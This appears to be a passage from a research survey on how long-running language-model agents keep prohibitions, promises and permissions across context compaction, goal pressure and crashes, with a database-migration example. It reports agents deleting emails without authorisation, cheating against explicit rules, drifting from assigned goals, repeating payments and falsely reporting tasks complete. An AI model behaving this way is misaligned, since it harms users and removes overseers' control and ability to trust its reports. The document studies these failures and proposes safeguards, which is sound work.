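Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that stuck to their plans but reacted to particular events, such as the target disappearing. These agents performed better than purely bold ones. Rao and Georgeff (1995) later cited the experiments, together with Bratman's book, to support the claim that beliefs, desires and intentions are critical to good performance when an agent has limited resources for deliberation.

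The third policy looks right for the migration. Each round of replanning by a language model takes time and costs money, and most of the database changes slowly, so the agent could follow its plan and reconsider only when an import fails, the disk is nearly full or a new message arrives. It should not cut back on checking its limits, because even a bold agent has to compare every purchase with its budget.

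Tileworld is a weak guide to anything beyond the choice of plan. It has a single score and no forbidden squares. No one relies on the agent to fill a particular hole, so changing plans harms no one.

### Commitments to someone else

The sales team would suffer if the agent changed its mind about the old system. In *Commitments for MAS*, a retrospective on multi-agent systems, Singh contrasts commitments of this sort with the older notion in AI, in which a single agent is committed to a belief or a course of action. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a social commitment as

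c = C(x, y, G, p)

where x is the debtor, who makes the commitment, y is the creditor, who receives it, and p is its content, the condition that the debtor must bring about. G is the group within which they deal with each other, and it settles disputes between them. The agent's promise is

C(agent, sales team, company, the old system stays up until Thursday)

The agent has kept the promise only if the old system stayed up. If the system went down, the agent has broken the promise, even if it believes the system is still running. Singh insists on this objective test, whereas in the theories above an agent's own beliefs can release it from a commitment.

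Singh lists six operations on a commitment and specifies who may perform each.

| Operation | Effect | Who may perform it | In the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Starts the commitment | The debtor, often by taking on a role | The agent makes its promise |
| Discharge | Satisfies the commitment | The debtor, by bringing about the condition | The agent keeps the old system up until Thursday |
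| Cancel | Revokes the commitment | The debtor, if the group's policy allows | The agent withdraws its promise |
| Release | Ends the commitment without success or failure | The creditor or the group | The sales team no longer needs the old system |
| Delegate | Replaces the debtor | The new debtor or the group | The IT department takes over the promise |
| Assign | Replaces the creditor | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | The sales team passes the benefit to the support team |

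The agent can make a promise just by stating it, but it generally has to do more than that to discharge one. It also can't pass the promise to someone who hasn't agreed to take it. According to Singh's lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), the agent that made the promise remains ultimately responsible even after a successful delegation. If the migration agent starts a sub-agent to watch the old server and the sub-agent fails, the migration agent still has to answer to the sales team.

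Cancellation is the operation most open to abuse. Singh thinks most commitments should be revocable, because agents need some flexibility, but that arbitrary cancellation would defeat the purpose of committing. A group's policy can forbid cancellation, allow it at will or attach a condition. For example, the company might let its agent cancel a promise to a colleague only after giving four hours' notice and offering an alternative.

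An agent can also set a commitment aside without ending it. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes a life cycle in which a suspended commitment becomes pending and can later become active again. This fits the migration agent's pause on Tuesday night, when the agent stops copying but still owes the company a finished migration.

### Why a ban must outlast the goal

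The ban on deletion resembles what Singh calls an "ought". The company is both the creditor and the group. The debtor cannot cancel, delegate or assign the commitment, and only the company can lift it.

An agent may drop a goal that has become impossible or pointless, because pursuing it further costs money and achieves nothing. Impossibility is never a reason to drop a prohibition, because the agent can always comply, here by not deleting anything. If it cannot finish the migration without deleting something, it should give up the migration.

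The agent therefore has to consider whether it can reach its goal within its limits, which is a narrower matter than whether it can reach the goal at all. Let E again be the envelope, the set of permitted trajectories, and let h be the history of the run so far. The goal φ lapses when

no trajectory in E that begins with h achieves φ

If the disk is full and the agent can continue copying only by deleting something, the migration has become impossible in this sense, even though one command would restart it. The agent should tell the company before it gives up, as it should under OpenAI's scope rule.

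Writing the ban as a persistent goal would be a mistake. The agent must believe that such a goal is not yet true, and on Monday the old records already exist. A designer could instead choose the goal "it is Saturday and nobody has deleted any old records". But if an employee accidentally deletes one record on Wednesday, that goal becomes impossible, so the agent drops it and every other record loses its protection. Rao and Georgeff's assumption that every intention ends causes a similar problem, because it covers intentions to keep something as it is. They point out that a designer could restrict the assumption to actions.

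Under the envelope's definition, a single deletion puts the trajectory outside E for good, so stopping there counts the same as deleting the rest. Singh criticises traditional logics of obligation for leaving no room for recovery after a breach. The company should apply the ban to each deletion separately and say what the agent must do after a breach, perhaps to stop at once and report it.

A limit should also hold when it seems to have lost its point. Suppose that by Friday afternoon every old record has a verified copy in the new database. If the ban existed only to prevent loss of data, a goal held only for that reason could now lapse, but the agent should still obey the ban. It knows only some of the company's reasons, and an auditor may need the originals. If the ban is no longer needed, the company pays for storage until someone lifts it, but ignoring a ban that still matters may lose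 the originals for good.

Mistakes about goals are usually easier to correct. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* describes agents that drop a goal when they believe it is impossible and may adopt it again if they find they were wrong. If the migration agent gives up on Friday's deadline because the import service seems permanently broken, and the service recovers an hour later, the agent can resume with little loss. For this to work after a compaction, the harness has to keep a note of the dropped goal and why the agent dropped it.

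Duties fall somewhere between goals and prohibitions. If the mail server is down on Wednesday evening, the agent can't send its report, and this shouldn't count as disobedience. But the duty applies again on Thursday, and the agent should send Wednesday's news as soon as the server is working.

### When a promise conflicts with a later instruction

An agent has promised the sales team that the old system will stay up until Thursday. On Wednesday morning, the project lead tells the agent to shut the system down at noon to save a day's hosting fee. In Singh's scheme, a successful instruction also creates a commitment, so the agent now has two commitments and cannot keep both. Singh does not settle such conflicts, but says that a theory may need to represent the strength of a commitment.

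The company can release the agent from its promise, but the lead's instruction may not be a release, because the lead may never have heard of the promise. The agent should mention the promise immediately and ask whether to go ahead. If the lead confirms the instruction and has authority over the old system, the agent should obey and warn the sales team. If the instruction had come from a colleague without that authority, the promise would stand.

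Another possible rule is that an agent stays committed to a requested goal unless the requester cancels the request. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* builds on a framework of this kind. The rule seems too strict for the migration, because it would let the sales team keep the company's server running against the company's wishes.

If the lead doesn't reply by noon, the agent should warn the sales team and shut the system down in a way that lets someone restart it within minutes. A human employee might leave it up for another hour, and the lead might well be grateful, but the agent's permission to keep the system running came from the company, and the agent can't extend that permission by making a promise. Otherwise anyone who could get the agent to promise something could override the company. Nor did the promise entitle the agent to buy storage without approval on Tuesday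 night. An order to stop the whole run would also take precedence over any promise, though an agent may not accept such an order.

This rule puts the cost of the conflict on the sales team, which did nothing wrong and may have arranged customer calls for Wednesday afternoon. The agent could have reduced that cost by promising less on Monday. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* uses a later version of Singh's notation,

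C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

in which the debtor undertakes to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. If the antecedent fails, the commitment expires and the debtor has not violated it. The agent could have promised to keep the old system up until Thursday provided that the company didn't order an earlier shutdown and that no unapproved spending was necessary. The sales team would then have known to ask the project lead for a firmer guarantee before it arranged the calls.

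## Do language-model agents keep their instructions and promises over long runs?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents remember the goal of a long task fairly well but often lose the rules about how to pursue it. Much of this loss happens during compaction, when the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Agents also break rules that are still in their context, and they do not reliably remember to do something later.

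### How an agent loses a rule

Suppose the company states the ban on deleting old records once, in its first message on Monday. By evening the context window is nearly full, so the harness has the model compact the conversation into a summary. The model records what it needs for the next step, such as which tables it has copied and which import failed. The model can continue working without the ban, so the summary may omit it. On Tuesday the model writes a second summary from the first, and it can't restore a rule that the first left out.

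The agent can recover much of the other missing information from its work. If it no longer knows which tables it has copied, it can check the new database. But a ban that the agent has obeyed leaves no trace there, because the old records still exist, just as they would if nobody had mentioned them.

A rule can also lose influence while it is still in the context, because the model has to weigh it against a growing mass of more recent text. An agent that deletes a record on Thursday may therefore have forgotten the ban, or it may have had the ban in its context and broken it. If q is the probability that the rule is missing after compaction, then

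P(breach) = q · P(breach | rule missing) + (1 − q) · P(breach | rule present)

Better record-keeping lowers q. It does nothing about the breaches that happen with the rule present.

### The email agent

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, posted on X that she had told her OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it rapidly delete emails from her inbox. Business Insider's report of 23 February quoted her as saying she "had to RUN" to her Mac mini.

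Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built an experiment around the incident. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. The harness compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

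These results roughly separate forgetting a rule from breaking a remembered one. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary omitted the rule (37 percent) and in two of the 25 whose summary kept it (8 percent). The rule was therefore missing from the summary in 28 of the 30 breaches.

When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session they describe, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. Restating the rule in a single sentence may not fully undo such a change.

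Compaction plausibly explains what happened to Yue's inbox, but this is an inference from a similar case. The experiment used one model, which also made deletions while the rule was visible to it.

### What summaries leave out

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 different instructions, inserting each into long histories of chat, tool use and research. The summaries kept 17 percent of them on average. They kept far more when the histories were shorter, reaching about 90 percent in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens. Labelling an instruction as important also helped, but in full-length tool-use histories the best combination of wording and summariser kept only 38 percent.

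Most of these summarisers were fairly small models. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied larger ones on tasks that take hours. In one test, agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no deriving their version from it, and no using the internet. The harness included an explicit instruction to keep such constraints in the summaries. Even so, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this rise may be because later summaries came disproportionately from the GPT models, which omitted more rules and seem to have summarised most often.

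The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, more frequent compaction hardly affected the quality of the finished work, so a company that judged its agent only by that work would not notice the missing rules.

The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave 269 instructions. The next summary kept 81 percent of them, far more than in the program test. Summaries omitted 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. For the migration agent, a summary would probably keep "copy all customer records" but would be much more likely to omit "do not delete the old ones."

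Models rely on the context more for some prohibitions than for others. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave seven models a rule, a stretch of harmless work and then a request that broke the rule. With the full history in view, no model complied with the request. After one compaction, they complied in 30 percent of episodes. The rate rose by 43 percentage points for a cap on purchases above 100 dollars, by 14 for a ban on destroying data in a live database, and not at all for a ban on disclosing personal data. Models learn to avoid some harmful actions in training, but they can learn one company's spending limit only from the context.

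These rates come from harsh compaction. When Chen allowed the summary 300 words instead of 15, the rule's survival rate rose from 23 to 88 percent, and the share of episodes in which the models broke it fell from 28 to 7 percent. The user also asked for the forbidden action, so a model without the rule often had no reason to refuse. Wang and colleagues' inbox test is more troubling because nobody asked for a deletion.

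### Forgetting a rule and breaking one

Chen also tested forgetting more directly. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, never broke the rule when the rule was visible in a long, uncompressed history. It broke the rule in 60 percent of episodes when it worked from a summary that left the rule out, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 percent of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's.

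Salle and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their program test. The agents that cheated began before the first compaction, while all three rules were still in the context, so compaction can't explain why they started. Cheating might instead cause the rule to be lost, since a model that is already copying the original may be less likely to include the rule against copying in its summary.

The studies' results probably differ because the agents had different incentives to break the rules. Chen's agents lost nothing by declining a single request, while copying an existing program saves hours of difficult work. If so, reminders will work best for rules that are easy to follow, such as whom to copy on an email, and less well for rules that make a task harder to finish.

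OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company's models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (a rollout is one complete run). Training for this ability produced a model that stayed aligned through longer rollouts. The post is useful evidence that the weakness appears outside artificial tests and that training can reduce it, but it gives no figures, so it doesn't show how much training helps. It also doesn't explain how OpenAI measured memory or whether compaction caused the problem.

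### Prohibitions and duties

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) studied rules that stay in the context throughout a conversation. Agents read a file with eight formatting rules, then investigated a fault in a web application. Three of the rules were duties, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. The agents had to write a report between 5 and 25 turns into the conversation.

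Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73 percent of reports at turn 5, 33 percent at turn 16 and 20 percent at turn 25. But it included the incident number every time. The amount of text seems to matter more than the number of turns. When Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of extra tool descriptions, Qwen 3.5's compliance with the rule against bullet points fell from 60 to 10 percent at turn 5.

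The paper's title claims more than these data support. Gamage reports rule-by-rule results for four of the 12 models, and most of the decay is in the bullet-point rule. Mistral Large 3 kept avoiding the first person almost perfectly. Qwen 3.5 failed at one duty, omitting a required closing tag from more than half its reports at every depth. Gemma 4 followed nearly every rule to the end. The specific rule and model seem to matter at least as much as whether the rule is a duty or a prohibition.

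There is still good reason to expect some difference, because each reply that contains the incident number gives the model another example to copy, while a reply without bullet points shows no visible sign of the rule. Once a reply includes a bullet point, that becomes an example too. Gamage thinks dilution by accumulated text is the main cause but grants that the study can't separate its effect from that of the model copying its own earlier replies.

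The migration agent's duty to send an evening report is self-reinforcing, because the agent can use Tuesday's report as a model for Wednesday's. A company that gets the report on time every evening learns little about whether the agent is still obeying the ban on deletion.

### Drifting away from a goal

Goals can also erode under pressure. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, then exposed it to news articles and emails that favoured the other goal without ever ordering a change. If φ_b is the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal when left alone, and φ_e is the share under pressure, the main drift score is

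GD = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

An agent that goes from 80 to 60 percent has a drift score of 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. A firmer instruction to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift in every model. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

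Those models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer ones, and almost all of the drift disappeared. Only GPT-4o-mini, included from the earlier study, still drifted. The researchers then gave each newer model GPT-4o-mini's history of bad decisions and let it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

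An agent that names the right goal but fails to pursue it has remembered the goal, and may not have decided to disobey. In a longer variant, several models invested new money correctly but left old money in the wrong stocks. Ambiguous instructions explain some failures of this kind. GPT-5-mini, for example, recovered fully only when its instructions said that the budget included existing holdings. The effect also differed in a simulated emergency room.

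These results matter whenever one model takes over a run from another. If the company uses a cheap model overnight and it starts deleting old records to save space, a better model that replaces it in the morning may treat deletion as normal practice. Changing the instructions midway may not help. When Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one.

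*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) identifies accumulated context as one of three likely causes of drift, along with outside pressure and the values a model acquired in training.

### Remembering to act later

To keep its promise to the sales team, the agent must also do the right thing at the right time. This requires what psychologists call prospective memory, the ability to remember an intended action and carry it out later. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) takes four steps from research on people: forming an intention, retaining it, noticing when to act, and acting. An agent can complete the first two and still get the timing wrong. If it intends to tell the sales team when the old system is about to close, a discussion on Tuesday about the closure may remind it of the message two days too early.

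Language models are much better at answering questions about the past than at remembering to act on an earlier intention, which is called prospective memory. In *TriggerBench* (2026), leading models recalled information on request about 98 percent of the time in contexts of up to 100,000 tokens, but their prospective memory was clearly worse in the same contexts. Models with strong reasoning noticed more of the occasions for a reminder, but some tended to give one whether or not it was needed.

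Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested eight models over a simulated week, roughly the length of the migration. Each agent had to carry on with another activity while checking whether any postponed task was due. The score, F1, combines precision P, the share of the agent's actions that were due, with recall R, the share of due tasks that it carried out:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best agent, based on GPT-5.4, scored 65.1 percent. An agent that did every task on time but acted just as often when nothing was due would score 67 percent. A low score can mean missed tasks, needless actions or both, and some of these errors matter more to a company than others. Shutting down the old system a day early breaks a promise, while an unnecessary evening report wastes a minute.

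### Keeping the rules outside the conversation

The obvious remedy is to have the harness store the rules separately and add them back to the context after every compaction. Researchers have tested several versions of this.

| Remedy | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reinsert the exact rule after every compaction (Chen) | Ordinary compaction | Agents broke the rule in 0 percent of episodes instead of 30 |
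| Restate the rule once after compaction (Wang and colleagues) | The same summary without the restatement | The agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions instead of 30 |
| Add a separate register of user instructions to the summary (Wang and colleagues) | Ordinary compaction | Models chose the permitted action in 93 to 96 percent of questions instead of about 54 |
| Ask the summariser to preserve instructions (Wang and colleagues) | The separate register | Summaries of chats kept under 40 percent of instructions; the register kept 90 |

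Chen's rules took up only about 47 tokens, so reinserting them used little context. Agents with reinserted rules completed 99 percent of permitted tasks, compared with 90 percent when the rule sat in the full history. Placing the rule in a system message that the harness never summarises worked equally well. However, Chen's rules were short and explicit, and reinsertion can't protect an expectation that nobody has put into words, such as leaving the "tel" field alone because the billing program reads it.

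A small model fills Wang and colleagues' register by reading each user message and copying out any instruction that should continue to apply. The table shows a large improvement, but each question offered only two answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. Because the small model reads only what users write, it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opens during the work. The harness also needs a way to remove an entry when the company lifts a ban.

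Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3. Gamage estimated these intervals from the decay curves, and none of the study's three experimental conditions included the repetition.

Saving the whole conversation to a file is a weaker substitute. Salle and colleagues found that it did not improve the agents' work. Also, an agent whose context no longer includes a ban has little reason to search old messages for it.

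To keep track of obligations that fall due later, an agent needs more than a list of rules. Shen (2026), in *Neither Layer Alone*, proposes a record for each intended action, listing its status, source, dependencies, conditions for remaining valid, and a date for review or expiry. Shen's position paper doesn't show that agents with such records keep more promises. The closest test is in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026), whose system keeps intentions in a structured store outside the conversation. It reports the best result yet on PM-Bench, with small models outperforming a published system built on larger ones. Liu and Gabriel had found that no single strategy worked best for every model, so a company would need to test such a store with the model it plans to use.

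In the migration, the record for the promise might name the sales team, the Thursday end date and anyone who may release the agent earlier. The harness can track the time and wake the agent when a dated entry falls due, so the model doesn't have to. But an entry such as "warn the sales team before any early shutdown" has no date, so the agent still has to recognise that Wednesday's instruction to save a day's hosting fee calls for the warning.

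## How should an agent resume after an interruption?

Rules and promises stored outside the conversation are also useful when the agent's whole process crashes. Suppose that at 14:00 on Wednesday the migration agent pays $45 for a faster import, which needs no approval, and its server crashes before the agent records the payment. An hour later the harness restarts the agent from a checkpoint saved at 13:55, in which buying the faster import is still the next step.

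The checkpoint was accurate when the harness saved it, but the agent has to find out what its own last actions and other people's actions have changed since then.

### What can continue

Four things might continue after the restart, and engineers can guarantee some of them much better than others.

| Continuity of | What it means after the restart | What engineering can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| State | The agent has the same saved data as before | An exact copy of anything in the harness's own storage |
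| Task | The agent neither loses nor repeats work | A great deal inside the harness, but outside it only what other services make possible |
| Authority | The agent still has permission for its next action | A check against the current permissions, but not that the permission still exists |
| Identity | The same agent has come back | Very little, since people don't agree on a test |

Identity matters least for the migration. If the harness restarts the job with a newer model, the sales team doesn't need to know whether this is the same agent, as long as someone keeps the promise about the old system. But changing the model carries a practical risk. Shen argues that stored records can in effect change meaning after an upgrade, because the harness was built around how the earlier model read them.

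Records can also contain too little information for any model to resume correctly. In Shen's example, an agent has a note to email a vendor after confirming approval. The approval may still be current, or someone may have replaced it since the last session. If the note looks the same in both cases, the model will do the same thing in both and be wrong in one. Shen suggests testing agents for "resumption fidelity", meaning whether they recognise after an interruption what they have done, what remains, what side effects they caused and what they can safely retry.

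### Checkpoints, replay and idempotence

The harness can also log actions and results, then replay the log to recover work done after the last checkpoint. Replay is safe if the harness only gives the recorded results back to the model, but it can be dangerous if the harness performs the actions again.

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

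Setting a customer's phone number to a particular value is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, but repeating a 45-dollar payment sends the money twice. A supplier can make payments safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label that the buyer attaches to a request. The supplier carries out the first request with a given label and answers any repeat with the original result.

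More frequent checkpoints cannot guarantee that an agent's records match the payments it has made. If the harness records a payment after making it, a crash in between leaves the payment unrecorded. If it records the payment first, a crash can leave a record of a payment that was never made. *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that no local protocol can join an irreversible action and an unrelated remote system into one all-or-nothing step. It recommends saving the intended action first and then, where possible, sending it through a queue that can safely repeat it.

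### The 45-dollar payment

If the agent starts again from Monday morning, it repeats two and a half days of copying. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) ran scripted eight-step tasks that failed at the last step. Starting over took 16 step attempts, while resuming from a checkpoint took nine.

Starting over can also make the agent overspend. The agent had spent 120 dollars before Wednesday and has now spent 165. If the harness resets its spending record to zero, the agent can spend another 500, for a total of 665. The harness therefore has to keep that record outside the state that a restart rolls back, as Zhang and Liu's system does with its action record.

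If the agent resumes from 13:55 without checking what it did after that, it buys the import again. It has then spent 210 dollars, but its record shows 165. The two purchases together may also exceed the approval threshold.

Checking the payment account first is much better, but it doesn't always work.

| What the agent does | The payment went through | The request was lost | The request is still on its way |
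|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from Monday | Pays twice and may repeat earlier purchases | Pays once but may repeat earlier purchases | Pays twice and may repeat earlier purchases |
| Resumes blindly | Pays twice | Pays once | Pays twice |
| Checks, and pays if it finds nothing | Pays once | Pays once | Pays twice |
| Repeats the request with the original key | Pays once | Pays once | Pays once |

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot fix the last column. Suppose the agent's policy always completes the purchase within time T if the request was lost. The agent can then complete it only by paying again, so it must pay again within T. Now suppose the request was only delayed, by more than T + λ, where λ is the time a payment takes to show up in the account. Until the agent pays again, it sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost, so it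 pays again here too. The delayed payment then also arrives, and the agent has paid twice.

If the agent knows that no request takes longer than some time Δ, it can avoid this by waiting for Δ + λ before it checks. Li notes that few services publish such a bound.

Li also measured how often this happens, using nine recent models and six simulated services that failed in controlled ways. When told to do everything exactly once, the strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5 percent of episodes where the action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost. They duplicated it in 56 percent of episodes where the request was still on its way. Offering an idempotency key for every action reduced duplicates across the test from 28 to 4 percent. When delays varied widely, even waiting an hour per episode reduced duplicates less than the keys did. In 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate,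 the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the company shouldn't rely on the evening report to find a second payment.

The harness should create the key and save it before sending the request. In Li's test with keys, all the remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it for the second. A restarted model that has lost the original key can only make up a new one, and the supplier will treat the retry as a new purchase.

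If the supplier doesn't accept keys, the agent should check the account, wait, and check again. If it still finds nothing, it should ask the project lead to call the supplier. In the meantime, the agent should keep copying at the ordinary speed.

### Harm during recovery

Li caused the failures deliberately, whereas Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked for failures that arose naturally in recorded runs of AppWorld. In this test, agents write code to operate simulated shopping, mail and payment applications. The agents' code had stopped with an error after some of its changes had taken effect, which leaves an agent in much the same position as a crash does.

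In a sample of 200 possible cases, the researchers confirmed 145 such failures. They estimate that about 25 percent of the recoveries did harm, with a 95 percent interval of 16 to 34 percent. The sample contained 30 harmful recoveries, and in all of them the damage remained when the run ended. Almost all the confirmed failures came from the shopping application, and most of the recordings are of older models, so the rate for current agents doing other work could be quite different.

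Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 repeated an earlier action, four destroyed existing data, and six made a new change that was wrong, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. Idempotency keys address only the repeats, and they depend on someone keeping track of the keys. In a pilot with 17 cases and one small model, keys chosen by the model didn't detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new key each time it rewrote its code.

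Trofimov and Novikov also considered having the harness recognise repeats by their content. This would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries, but it would also have matched changes the task required in 30 cases. Similarly, the migration agent might correctly buy two 45-dollar imports on different days, and only a record of its intentions would distinguish the second purchase from an accidental repeat.

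The agents that destroyed data had treated a failure as a reason to clean up. The researchers conclude that the traces of the failed code are "evidence of what was done but not a permission". If the migration agent finds a half-copied table after the crash, the table shows where copying stopped, but the agent still has to check that it is allowed to delete the rows and start the table again.

### When permission ends during the outage

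Now suppose that at 14:30, while the agent is down, the project lead notices wrong phone numbers in the new database and withdraws the agent's permission to write to it. The checkpoint from 13:55 still lists write access.

If the lead has disabled the agent's database account, the next write will fail. The agent may mistake this for another technical fault and try to work around it, so the error message should make clear that the company withdrew access on purpose. If the lead has only changed the written policy, the password will still work, and a restarted agent that relies on its checkpoint will keep writing to the database.

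Permission can also end without anyone revoking it, for example if the agent's password or time limit expires during the outage. After a restart, the harness has to check the current time and permissions instead of relying on those saved in the checkpoint. It also has to distinguish a crash from an order to stop, because otherwise a program that automatically restarts the agent would override the order.

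### The Continuity Kernel

He and Yu propose a control layer for this called the Continuity Kernel. They define continuity as "an unbroken, authorized lineage of accepted heads on one branch". A branch is a single history of the agent's state, and its head is the version that currently counts. Storage may contain other versions, such as drafts, rejected changes and old checkpoints, but being stored does not give them authority. He and Yu say their definition has nothing to do with consciousness or with whether the agent behaves like the same agent.

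In this design, a model, a tool or a human operator may propose a new state, but only the kernel can activate it by making it the new head. Each proposal must name the head it builds on, and the kernel rejects it if that head has since changed. The kernel also checks the proposal against the permissions in force beforehand, so a single change can't both grant the agent write access and use it. Slow work, such as gathering evidence, happens before activation. The kernel then runs the final checks and makes the change in one short transaction, so no one can withdraw a permission unnoticed between the checks and the change.

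To restore a checkpoint, the kernel creates a new head from old and current material. Leaving out an optional conversion between data formats,

X′ = Restore(X_c, X_k)  and  Γ′ = Γ_c

where X_c is the current state, X_k is the checkpoint and Γ_c is the current set of permissions. The restored state X′ takes selected parts from the checkpoint and the rest from the present. The permissions Γ′ always come from the present. After Wednesday's outage, the agent would recover its notes on the import but not its right to write to the database.

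The kernel also handles restarts in which the first copy of the agent was only stuck and starts running again after a second copy has taken over. Before activating the new copy, the kernel removes the old one's right to change the shared state and raises a version number. Any change the old copy attempts after that fails because it carries the old number.

He and Yu tested the rules on a small model of the kernel, with one branch and a handful of proposals and agents. A program tried every sequence of up to seven steps. It reached 2,808,230 states and found no violation of the properties the researchers had specified. Faults in protocols often show up in short sequences, so this is useful evidence that the rules are consistent with each other. The test didn't cover longer sequences, and about 80 percent of the states were at the seventh step, where the program checked the states themselves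 but not what could follow from them.

The search also does not show that a real database would carry out the rules correctly during a power failure. The guarantees depend on assumptions, including that every change to the agent's state passes through the kernel. The kernel can prevent two accepted records of the same payment, but the payment supplier is outside the kernel, so the company can still pay twice if the connection to the supplier is faulty. If the company keeps its permissions in a separate remote system, notice that a permission has been withdrawn may reach the kernel late.

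### Choosing a place to resume and a next step

With its permissions up to date, the agent still has to choose a checkpoint and decide what to do from there. Zhang and Liu call this choice recoverability. In their contract, a recovery system must either select a starting point together with an action or withhold automatic continuation. If b is a checkpoint and r an action, the permitted choices are

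{(b, r) : current evidence supports b, and the rules allow r from b}

A good checkpoint therefore doesn't make every next action allowable. The 13:55 checkpoint may describe the copied tables perfectly, but the rules might not allow a new purchase from it while nobody knows whether the payment went through. The system may still continue from that checkpoint with a different action, such as checking the payment account.

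The latest checkpoint is not always the right one to restore. Zhang and Liu built four deterministic tests in which a system saved an approved version of a document or table, then a newer version that a check or policy had excluded. After a failure, an ordinary system restored the newer version in all four tests, while a system that followed the contract restored the approved one. They then repeated the comparison with 20 pairs of real files whose text was written by a language model. The ordinary system restored the excluded version every time, and the system that followed the contract never did.

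Both systems restored every chosen version exactly and ended with a correct result in all 24 tests, so the new system didn't produce better final work. Zhang and Liu argue that anyone who judged only the final result would miss the improper starting point. In the migration, the agent might resume from a version with wrong phone numbers and correct them by Friday. The final check would show no errors, but staff might have called the wrong customers on Thursday.

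The perfect scores show only that a program followed the rules it was given. In another set of tests, the system had to continue in some cases and stop in others, either because its evidence had expired or because an earlier outside action was unresolved. It made the right decision in all 36 runs, but the researchers supplied the relevant facts. An agent resuming after a real interruption would spend most of its effort finding them. The researchers also tested file recovery and permission checks in separate programs, so they have not shown the two working together.

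### Carrying doubts and budgets forward

An agent can lose track of an uncertain action by making a new plan. If the restarted agent drops "buy the faster import" and writes a plan that begins "prepare the import service", its list may no longer include the unresolved payment, even though the new plan calls for the same purchase under another name.

*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that prevents this for agents that control devices. The agent may revise its plan freely, but a separate record keeps every unresolved outcome and the remaining budgets for actions, observations and retries. Changing the plan does not clear the outcomes or refill the budgets. When the agent asks to repeat an action, the system distinguishes four situations.

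| What the evidence shows | What the agent may do | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| The action failed | Retry, if the rules allow it and retries remain | The supplier confirms that it declined the payment |
| The action worked, but something later undid it | Repair, if the next step needs it | The import service was in fast mode and has switched back |
| Nobody knows whether the action worked | Look for evidence or stop | The payment is missing from the account but may still arrive |
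| The action worked and its effect remains | Not repeat it | The company has the faster import |

A repair uses up one unit of the action budget but no retries. If b_p, b_v and b_r are the remaining actions, observations and retries, a repair changes them to

(b_p − 1, b_v, b_r)

The system doesn't allow a repair until the outcome of the original action is resolved, so the agent can't get extra retries by labeling them repairs.

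Li and colleagues compared the system with direct control and with their own versions of two published methods in 17 simulated situations. The system completed all 14 tasks it was supposed to complete and sent no commands that broke the rules, while the alternatives sent 10, 14 and 14. No language model took part, and each method ran only once in each situation, so the comparison tests the logic of the rules more than the behavior of agents.

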